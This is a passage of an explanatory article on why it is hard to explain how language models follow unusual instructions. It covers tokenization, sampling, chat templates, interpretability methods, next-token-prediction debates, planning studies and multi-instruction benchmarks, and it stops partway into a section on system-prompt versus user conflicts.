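# Why it is hard to explain how language models follow unusual instructions

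## What happens when a language model is given an instruction?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models and direct them largely in plain language. They put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. These instructions may set a role, a tone, an output format or a list of subjects to avoid. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) describe system prompts as the main way practitioners influence a model's behaviour, and observe that their effect on the computation inside the model is still poorly understood.

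Most instructions are ordinary ones, such as "answer in French". An unusual instruction is one whose particular combination of demands is unlikely to occur in the text from which the model learned. Take this invented example, which comes from no experiment:

> You are the keeper of a lighthouse logbook. Open every answer with the wind direction. Never write the word "because". Give all numbers as ship's bells. When someone asks about the future, describe the past instead.

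Suppose a user then asks whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow. An answer that meets all five demands might be: "Wind south-west and freshening. Rain crossed the harbour yesterday at four bells, and the glass had been falling since dawn." The instruction also leaves a lot unspecified. For example, ship's bells only count from one to eight, marking the half-hours of a four-hour watch, so it is unclear how the keeper should state the population of Portugal.

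### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything, as the "h" shows. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 200,019 for gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI has released for anyone to download, and 196,608 for Solar Open, a model from the South Korean company Upstage.

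Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, the next-token distribution:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose that after the word "Wind" the model gives "south" a probability of 0.6, "north" 0.3 and "from" 0.1 at temperature 1 (made-up figures). At temperature 0.5 these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Low temperatures thus favour the most likely token, and high ones give rare tokens more of a chance. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, warn that very peaked distributions lead to repetitive text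 and very flat ones to incoherent text. Many experiments avoid chance by always taking the top-scoring token, a method known as greedy decoding.

The model picks one token at a time, so an answer takes many rounds. The *LLM Course documentation* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, divides each round into four steps: look back over all the earlier tokens, compute the probabilities, pick a token, and check whether to stop. The new token joins the input for the next round. Once the model has written "Wind south-west", everything after it depends on those words as well as on the instruction, and in this basic loop the model cannot delete them.

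Because a model's output is sampled, the same prompt can produce a compliant answer on one run and a failure on the next. Researchers therefore usually measure a compliance rate, the share of sampled answers that pass a stated test of whether they follow the instruction. A text search is enough to test "never write 'because'", but somebody has to judge whether an answer follows "you are the keeper of a lighthouse logbook". Small chances of failure also add up over a long answer. If an answer has thirty places where "because" would fit, and the model picks it 2% of the time at each, then about 45% of answers will contain the word ($1 - 0.98^{30}$, treating the places as independent).

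### Base models and post-training

The model's scores depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training. In the first phase, pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the right token. This penalty grows as $p$ falls, from about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to about 4.6 at 0.01. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

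A base model continues documents, and its training doesn't single out requests as things to fulfil. It can still serve as a crude assistant. The traditional method, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is to write a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model continue the Assistant's part. In 2021, one team put fourteen sample conversations before the real one, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation.

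Developers now train the base model again in a stage called post-training. Keller and Eisenmann describe its main forms. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples that pair a request with a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Developers of "reasoning" models also train them to write out working before the answer. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's instruction-following comes from post-training. Post-training does not change the loop in which the model computes a distribution over the next token and the software draws from it.

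### What the model receives

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, although the screen shows an exchange between two parties. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, stresses that a chat model continues that sequence just as a base model does, and that only special marker tokens divide it into messages.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a convenient example because OpenAI has published the exact format. A message consists of an opening marker (token number 200006), the name of a role, a second marker (200008), the text, and a closing marker (200007). In the lighthouse case, the string would begin with a short system message that gives the model's identity, the date and the amount of reasoning wanted. The lighthouse instruction comes next, in a message with the role "developer", OpenAI's name here for what most people call the system prompt. The user's question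 about Lisbon follows. The string ends with one more opening marker and the word "assistant".

The model then produces tokens in a loop. A gpt-oss model usually writes its reasoning first, in a part of the output labelled "analysis", and then the reply for the user in a part labelled "final". The software stops the loop when the model produces token 200002.

Hugging Face warns that if a programmer leaves off the last opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Using another model's markers sharply reduces performance. OpenAI also ranks the roles, so that when instructions conflict, the system message takes priority over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. A model follows this ranking only as far as training has made it do so, because the string itself cannot enforce it.

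### Layers, attention heads and activations

The model turns the incoming tokens into scores using a stack of layers. It first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then updates the vector at every position in the text. The 17 models that Usama and Chang examined have between 18 and 80 layers. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, the larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, and it uses 5.1 billion of those parameters for each token.

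Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, small units that carry information from one position to another. For the token at hand, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is, takes a mixture of information from those positions weighted by relevance, and adds the result to the current vector. Keller and Eisenmann use the word "bat", whose vector may at first hold features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" occurs earlier in the text, attention can clear the animal features away. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update from layer $l$ to the next as a sum, which, with some detail left out, is

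$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{feed-forward}(x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}))$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

All the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output are its activations. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, while the activations are computed anew for every text. A system prompt therefore does not change the parameters and can affect the answer only through the activations (and the tokens that the model then produces). In the lighthouse case, attention heads have to carry some information about wind direction from the instruction to the position where the answer begins, since only attention moves information between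 positions.

### Probes, patching and steering

You can think of the vector at one position as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that many features of a text correspond to directions in that space, so moving in one direction might mean "more formal" and moving in another might mean "more French". Three of the field's common tools require access to the numbers in these vectors.

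A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and uses the total to predict the property. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a system instruction and a user instruction that contradicted each other, and trained probes on the activations just before the answer began. The best probe predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier given only which instructions and phrasings were used.

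Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another to see whether the output changes. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) used this method in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* Their prompts listed "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asked for the glyph. They then replaced the activations at the key word with those from a run that asked for the fruit. In the early layers, this often changed the answer from "sigma" to "orange", but beyond a certain layer it almost never did.

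Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) recorded activations for requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a formatting demand, and used the average difference as the direction. When new requests contained no written demand, the models' answers met it by accident about 10% of the time. Adding the direction while the models processed these requests raised that to about 30%.

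Probing, patching and steering test different things. A probe can show that information is present, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee the model uses it. Patching tests for a causal role but requires many runs. Steering tests whether a direction is enough to change behaviour, though it is often unclear how far the effect extends to new cases. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a direction can separate outcomes well but have little effect when used for steering. On the four conflicts they used for steering, the model followed the system instruction 13% of the time. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 16%, while adding the average of four separate probe directions raised it to 53%.

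### What an explanation has to cover

There are three facts to account for, and the lighthouse instruction can illustrate each of them.

Models often follow combinations of demands that were not in their training data, and a current assistant would probably make a decent attempt at the logbook. If a writer picked each of five demands from a list of a thousand, there would be $10^{15}$ possible instructions, far more than the number of documents in any training collection. Stolfo and colleagues point out that demands about format, length and wording also have too many variants for developers to write post-training examples of them all.

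Models also drop some of the demands. The keeper might open with the wind and stay in character for three paragraphs, then write "because" in the fourth, or forecast tomorrow's rain. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because compliance with simple demands was at least 94% across the eight models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested when nothing contradicted those demands. A good account should therefore predict which demands a model will drop when it is given several together, and under what conditions.

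Behaviour also shifts in ways the instruction never mentioned. The keeper might use shorter sentences, avoid mentioning satellites, or state guesses as fact more readily. In a real example from Hugging Face's guide, programmers told a model called Zephyr-7B to answer in the style of a pirate and asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model correctly answered none, but offered "a hearty plate o' grog" as an example of food, although grog is a drink. The instruction concerned style, but it seems to have affected the content too. More seriously, Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which system prompts raised or lowered traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Usama and Chang found that prompts assigning a character measurably changed the activations in about half of a model's layers on average, compared with 7% for safety instructions. Some of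 these shifts are sensible, though. A human actor given the same part would also avoid mentioning satellites, and it can be hard to tell a sensible reading of the instruction from a side effect.

Researchers have put forward several explanations, and more than one of them could be true at once:

- The model continues text by recombining patterns from its training data, in this case those of logbooks, weather reports and sea stories.
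- Post-training has taught the model a general skill of following instructions, which carries over to combinations that no training example contained.
- The model infers a latent concept from the prompt, meaning a hidden task, topic or kind of speaker that would make such a text likely, and continues accordingly.
- The model learns the task on the spot, through a learning process that runs in its activations while its parameters stay fixed.
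- The model produces the speech of a persona, a character whose traits tend to appear together, so that asking for some of the traits brings in the others.
- Each demand contributes its own direction to the activations, and the answer depends on how these directions combine or interfere.

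## What does next-token prediction explain, and what does it leave out?

People often explain a language model's behaviour by saying that it just predicts the next token. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* mentions a common form of this view, that AI models are only sophisticated autocomplete machines. In the lighthouse case, the explanation would be that the model wrote "Wind south-west" because those words were likely to come next. That is true, but it would have been equally true if the model had ignored the instruction and written "Tomorrow will be sunny". Whether the phrase explains anything depends on what it means, and people use it to make at least three claims:

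- The model reproduces word sequences that were frequent in its training text (the frequency claim).
- Developers trained the model by rewarding good predictions of the next token (the training claim).
- The model's output is a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens so far (the output claim).

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A hand-written program could output next-token probabilities without any training. A model trained on prediction might also do well without storing any long sequences.

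### Any writer can be described as a next-token predictor

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the output claim in exact form. A language model is a map $p_\theta: \mathcal{V}^{\text{Fin}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{V})$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $\mathcal{V}^{\text{Fin}}$ is the set of finite strings of tokens, $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. As *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) points out, these next-token probabilities also fix the probability of any longer string. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

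$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This is the chain rule of probability. If "Wind" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "south" has 0.6 after that, and a full stop has 0.2 after both, then the answer begins with "Wind south." 6% of the time.

The rule also works in reverse. Take any process that produces text, and define the next-token probability as the chance that its text begins with the longer string, divided by the chance that it begins with the shorter one:

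$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{p(y_{<t} \mid x)}$$

When you multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only $p(y \mid x)$. This is true however the process works. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, for every distribution over sequences, there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it.

Suppose a lighthouse keeper chooses each logbook entry in full before writing it. The keeper writes "Wind south, rain" on 50% of days, "Wind south, fog" on 20% and "Wind north, fog" on 30%. Suppose also that a next-token predictor gives "south" a probability of 0.7 after "Wind", and "rain" a probability of 5/7 after "Wind south,". It will write "Wind south, rain" on $0.7 \times 5/7 = 50\%$ of days and match the keeper on the other entries too, so you couldn't tell which of them wrote the logbook even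 from years of entries.

The claim that a language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token is therefore consistent with any behaviour. A model that always obeys an instruction produces such a distribution, and so does one that never obeys, or one that obeys for three paragraphs and then stops.

Some critics try to derive predictions from the token-by-token loop. One argument is that errors compound over a long answer, as the small chances of writing "because" do in the lighthouse case. Extending this to every token assumes only one right answer, but most instructions allow many wordings. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the argument concerns only carrying out a plan. The model may still have learned a good plan, which a program that checks the output and backtracks might recover. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) quote another objection, that a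 system which spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. The computation per token is limited, but by the fixed number of layers rather than by next-token prediction, and writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation before answering.

### Could the model be looking the answer up?

The strictest version of the frequency claim is that the model finds the prompt in its memory and returns whatever came next. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, now called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a good reply to every question a judge might ask. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat the idea that language models work this way as the hypothesis to refute. There is some reason to take it seriously, since neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, and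 lawsuits have documented cases where GPT-4 reproduced long stretches of copyrighted text.

Arithmetic rules lookup out for a long, new instruction. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $(10^5)^{500} = 10^{2500}$ different prompts of 500 tokens. Millière and Buckner give the training set of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, as 3.6 trillion tokens. At most one 500-token passage can start at each token, so that text contains fewer than $10^{13}$ of them, and a training set a thousand times larger would contain fewer than $10^{16}$. Admittedly, nearly all of the $10^{2500}$ strings are gibberish. But if a writer had only two sensible options at each token, there would still be $2^{500}$ sensible prompts, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$. (Many real system prompts are copies of popular templates, so the calculation applies only to text that somebody has newly composed.)

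The model might still match shorter pieces, since five-word phrases recur all the time. Older language models, called n-gram models, worked roughly this way, estimating the next word from how often short word combinations occurred. Such a model could not follow the lighthouse instruction for long, since after a sentence or two the ban on "because" would lie outside the few words it uses. Attention heads in newer models make many earlier tokens available at once. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) gives this as a reason why these models can produce whole coherent essays.

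A stronger reply is that the model recombines familiar patterns. Millière and Buckner accept a similar view, arguing that language models blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce new outputs. They note that many empiricist philosophers have seen such blending as a possible basis for creativity and rational decisions. The recombination view may well be right, and it need not be dismissive of what models can do. But it is still too vague to predict how a model will respond to a given instruction.

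To make predictions, people who think language models recombine patterns from their training text would first have to define a pattern. If patterns are phrases, a model should have trouble with "when someone asks about the future, describe the past instead", because few texts answer questions that way. If a pattern can be as abstract as "text that obeys a rule stated earlier", the model should manage, but then the view is hard to distinguish from the idea that the model has a general skill of following instructions. Supporters would also need a rule for conflicts. Replies to questions about tomorrow's weather usually contain forecasts, so the rule would have to determine whether the model follows that pattern or the instruction. Finally, they would need a measure of how far a prompt is from the training text, so that researchers could rank prompts by how likely they are to fail before testing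 them. Without these details, supporters can explain any result afterward as good or bad recombination.

Experiments on an artificial dataset called SCAN show that a network's ability to handle new combinations depends on the details of its architecture and training. SCAN contains commands such as "jump twice", each with one correct sequence of actions (JUMP JUMP), and the test commands combine familiar elements in ways that the training commands do not. Millière and Buckner report that early neural networks did much worse on the new combinations than on the training set. Many later Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) reached good or perfect accuracy after researchers changed the architecture, added training data or trained the networks on many related tasks. Researchers hoped that all of these networks would recombine familiar patterns, so nobody could have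 used that description to predict which would succeed. They built such datasets because they can almost never rule out that a model trained on much of the internet has already encountered the pattern being tested.

### What the training claim can and cannot settle

Base models are trained to predict the next token, but this describes only part of the training of assistants, which also go through post-training. When an assistant lapses into continuing the user's text, that may be a trace of the original objective. The dispute is over what next-token training implies.

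Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for arguing that a system cannot have some capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. Anyone making such an argument also needs evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the capacity, so "it only predicts tokens, so it cannot really be following the instruction" fails as it stands. But exposing the fallacy does not show that the model has the capacity. Millière and Buckner hold that facts about architecture, training objective, model size and data often cannot settle such questions, and that researchers have to examine the behaviour and internal workings of trained models.

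Grzankowski and colleagues argue that calling a language model a next-token predictor "sells LLMs short" because the label loses explanations. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and poor on whisking an egg. The same reasoning applies to a single model that follows one instruction but not another. A defender of the label could answer that prediction and the training data together explain the baseball case. That seems right, but the data then accounts for the difference between the models, and for an unusual instruction the relevant data is missing.

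They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it for play. Developers likewise refine language models to answer questions and give advice, so on this view "next-token predictor" is an outdated description of what the models are for. The argument bears much more on what to call the models than on what they will do with a given prompt.

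Critics have targeted the philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan for calling next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what a language model does. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the reductionist reading of that remark and says it would have been better to write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction than that they can be "reduced to" it. Shanahan still defends a strict description of the bare model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over possible next tokens, which does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. The description is meant to urge caution with words such as "belief". A simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water, and Shanahan thinks the word fits better as systems gain images, tools and bodies. This is a sensible warning against saying too quickly that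 a model "decided" to disobey, but it doesn't help predict when a model will disobey.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes what a system was trained to do from how it works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers. Similarly, training a model to predict tokens can produce a mechanism that involves no explicit guessing about which tokens tend to follow which. Alexander adds that human brains also learn largely by predicting their next sensations, but his argument requires only that one objective can lead to many mechanisms. Finding out which mechanism a model has requires examining its internals.

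### Planning ahead for a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, produces particular outputs. They trained a second network to approximate the model's computation using 30 million "features". Most features are inactive on any given text, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". They traced which features had raised the probability of a particular output, then tested the resulting hypothesis by changing those features in the original model.

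In one case, researchers asked a model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

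They then suppressed those two features and added one for "green", one token position at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. The features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

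Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Still, intervening in the original model gives much better evidence than a probe would. The interventions show that a model that outputs one token at a time can choose a later word first and write towards it.

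Later work on open models has had more mixed results. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model complete the second line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line already made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in small models.

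*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires an internal representation that causes the model both to produce the later word and to prepare a suitable context for it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed, and suppressing its "accountant" features made it do worse. Hanna and Ameisen found little such preparation in couplets. When they steered the models towards a new rhyme, the larger ones often produced it, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

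Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers intervene. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing the activations there could change the last word of the second line, even in a model that only uses the first line's rhyme word when the second line is nearly finished. Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit that does roughly this. The line break is a better place to test, and most open models show no effect there. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. But when they patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The effect was near zero in Qwen3-32B and in Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice Gemma's size.

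Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also looked for the effect in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Patching the line break moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition on the Claude result rather than a refutation, because the models were far smaller and the tools were different.

The phrase "it predicts the next token" is true of all these models, since they all output next-token distributions and began with training on next-token prediction. It therefore doesn't distinguish the models that seem to settle on the rhyme at the line break from those that keep referring back to the earlier word.

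### Deciding where to break a line

The second Anthropic study examines a plain case of next-token prediction, which is predicting where each line ends in text with a fixed maximum line width. Much of the text in training sets is formatted this way. In the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters, the first line stops after "our", at 34 characters, because a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42. A person can see the margin, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has.

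Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped a range of prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. The researchers then averaged its activations for each number of characters since the last line break. These 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

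The curve makes sense as a compromise. If the model stored the count along a straight line, it would need very large numbers to keep 41 distinct from 42, and it could not easily compare the count with the width. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable, and the model can rotate it to compare the count with the width.

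To detect that the margin is near, certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count to line up with a similar curve for the line width. They leave a small offset, so the match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a fairly precise estimate of the characters remaining. The model represents this estimate and the length of the likely next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

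Gurnee and colleagues checked this account by changing the model's activations. Deleting the six-dimensional space early in the model hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In a passage where the true count was 42, they replaced the activations with the averages for other counts, and the model's line-break prediction changed accordingly.

The training objective explains a good deal about why models learn to predict line breaks. Line breaks are common in the training text, and predicting them lowers the model's penalty, so we would expect it to learn the skill. But no one could have derived the rotating curves from the objective, and other solutions may exist. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Unusual instructions also may not have such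 tidy mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the structure may be so crisp because the model does the task so well and has had enormous practice at it.

### Failures that come from the objective

Some predictions do follow from the training claim alone, and in the best-known case the model fails. In ordinary training, a model learning to predict the fifth token of an answer receives the four correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple puzzle in which it does harm.

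The puzzle is a graph with a central node and several arms. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. If the arms are 7→2→9→3 and 7→4→8→5, and the goal is 5, the answer is 7, 4, 8, 5. The hard part is choosing 4 over 2, which requires tracing the path back from 5. After that, each step is trivial, since 4 and 8 each have only one onward connection.

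During training, the model receives the correct 4 when it has to predict 8, so it learns to look up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more about the route as a whole from the later tokens. It can learn more only from predicting the first step, where a partly correct method gets no credit.

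Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two Transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs until the models fit the training data perfectly. As expected, the models did no better on new graphs of the same shape than picking an arm at random, which gives 50% accuracy with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many arms.

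Two changes to the training support the diagnosis. When the models learned to write the path backwards from the goal, so that no step required looking ahead, even those trained from scratch solved the puzzle. When the researchers hid the correct earlier tokens during training, some models solved the easier graphs in the normal direction, though most could not fit the training data at all. The chain rule guarantees that a correct next-token predictor for this puzzle exists, but training with teacher forcing did not produce it.

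Several groups have since studied the puzzle. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again reports that models trained in the ordinary way perform at chance level. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that models of the usual type can represent a solution, but leaves open whether they can learn one by teacher forcing.

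Changing the training objective helps. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds a second training task, which is to predict the order of upcoming tokens. On graphs with five arms of length five, only the model trained this way reached perfect accuracy, and models trained to predict several tokens at once failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports gains from training a model to predict its own next internal state, but calls the results inconclusive. It also notes that some other methods had done better partly because they trained on new graphs in every batch rather than on a fixed set of 200,000.

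The effect may extend beyond puzzles. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to find shortest paths were biased towards learning inefficient worked solutions over efficient ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason the models they studied plan weakly. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", training supplies the correct "an" anyway, and the model can continue from there. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers would remove that help, so they expect it to put more pressure on models to plan.

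This suggests that instructions should be harder to follow when they make an early word depend on later ones than when they do the reverse. We could not have predicted this from the phrase "it predicts the next token" alone. For example, models should fail more often at "Begin your answer by stating how many words it contains" than at "End your answer by stating how many words it contains", even though both require the same count. The gap should be widest in base models, and it should shrink when a model can draft its answer before replying, because the later words are then already in the draft.

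## How well do unusual instructions work?

Current assistants are good at following single, simple instructions. A standard test called IFEval uses 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Alibaba's Qwen team reports a score of 95.0 on it for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model. Models follow instructions less reliably when there are many of them or when they contradict each other. More strangely, prompts that seem unrelated to a task, or that no person can read, appear to change how well a model does it.

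### When demands pile up

Some researchers report the share of demands that a model meets, and others report the share of answers that meet every demand. The second share falls much faster as demands are added. If a model meets each of $k$ demands with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, it meets all of them with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, that is 59% for five demands and 35% for ten. A drop in perfect answers is therefore evidence that demands interfere with each other only if $p$ also falls as $k$ grows.

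In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) found that models follow a smaller share of their instructions when given more of them. They asked 20 models for a business report containing a list of keywords, and varied the length of the list from 10 to 500. At 500, even the best model included only 68% of the keywords. In *Instruction Capacity*, a review of such studies, Kutomanov (2026) describes how the pattern of decline differed between models. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to some number of keywords and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined exponentially.

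These figures are out of date for the best models. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a company blog post from 2026, reports a roughly tenfold improvement within a year when the test was rerun on newer models. Keywords are also an easy test of following many demands at once, because the demands are all alike and a few words satisfy each one. The lighthouse instruction mixes five different kinds of demand.

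In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada and colleagues combined up to ten demands, which varied a lot in difficulty. Given one demand at a time, GPT-4o always included a title when asked and avoided forbidden words 95% of the time, but it met one kind of character-counting demand only 62% of the time. Kutomanov reports that when ten demands were combined, only 21% of answers met them all, as checked by a program. If failures were independent, a model that met each demand 86% of the time would do about as badly, so much of the drop may come from multiplying the individual success rates. A formula that used only the number of demands predicted the share of perfect answers with an error of about 10%, even for combinations it had not been fitted to.

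Real system prompts are longer and messier. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from working agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 demands each. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly.

Kutomanov's own experiment reduces the task to replacing words in a meaningless text. The model receives a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Each rule has only one right outcome wherever it applies, so a program can check every replacement. Across 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. The experiment tested only one old, small model, but the result suggests that a model can fail to follow many instructions at once even when none of them is difficult or conflicts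 with another.

It is harder to predict which demands a model will drop. With long keyword lists, most errors are omissions. At 150 to 200 keywords, models missed late keywords noticeably more often than early ones, but the gap closed again at the highest numbers. In experiments by Mittal (2026), which Kutomanov summarises, models had to meet format demands while doing another task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for demands about the end of the answer, and hardly fell for prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%.

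So the models could carry out those demands but probably lost track of them. On this evidence, the lighthouse keeper should be more likely to forget a required closing line than to write "because". Forgetting could also hide the difficulty of demands that make an early word depend on later ones, because forgetting causes errors late in the answer, while those demands would cause errors early.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

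A user may ask for something that the system prompt rules out, such as a plain forecast from the lighthouse keeper. Developers generally want the system prompt to take priority. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in six models. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory demands, such as English against French, or at least 10 sentences against fewer than 5. One demand went in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task. Each pair was also tested with the demands swapped, and a program checked the answers.

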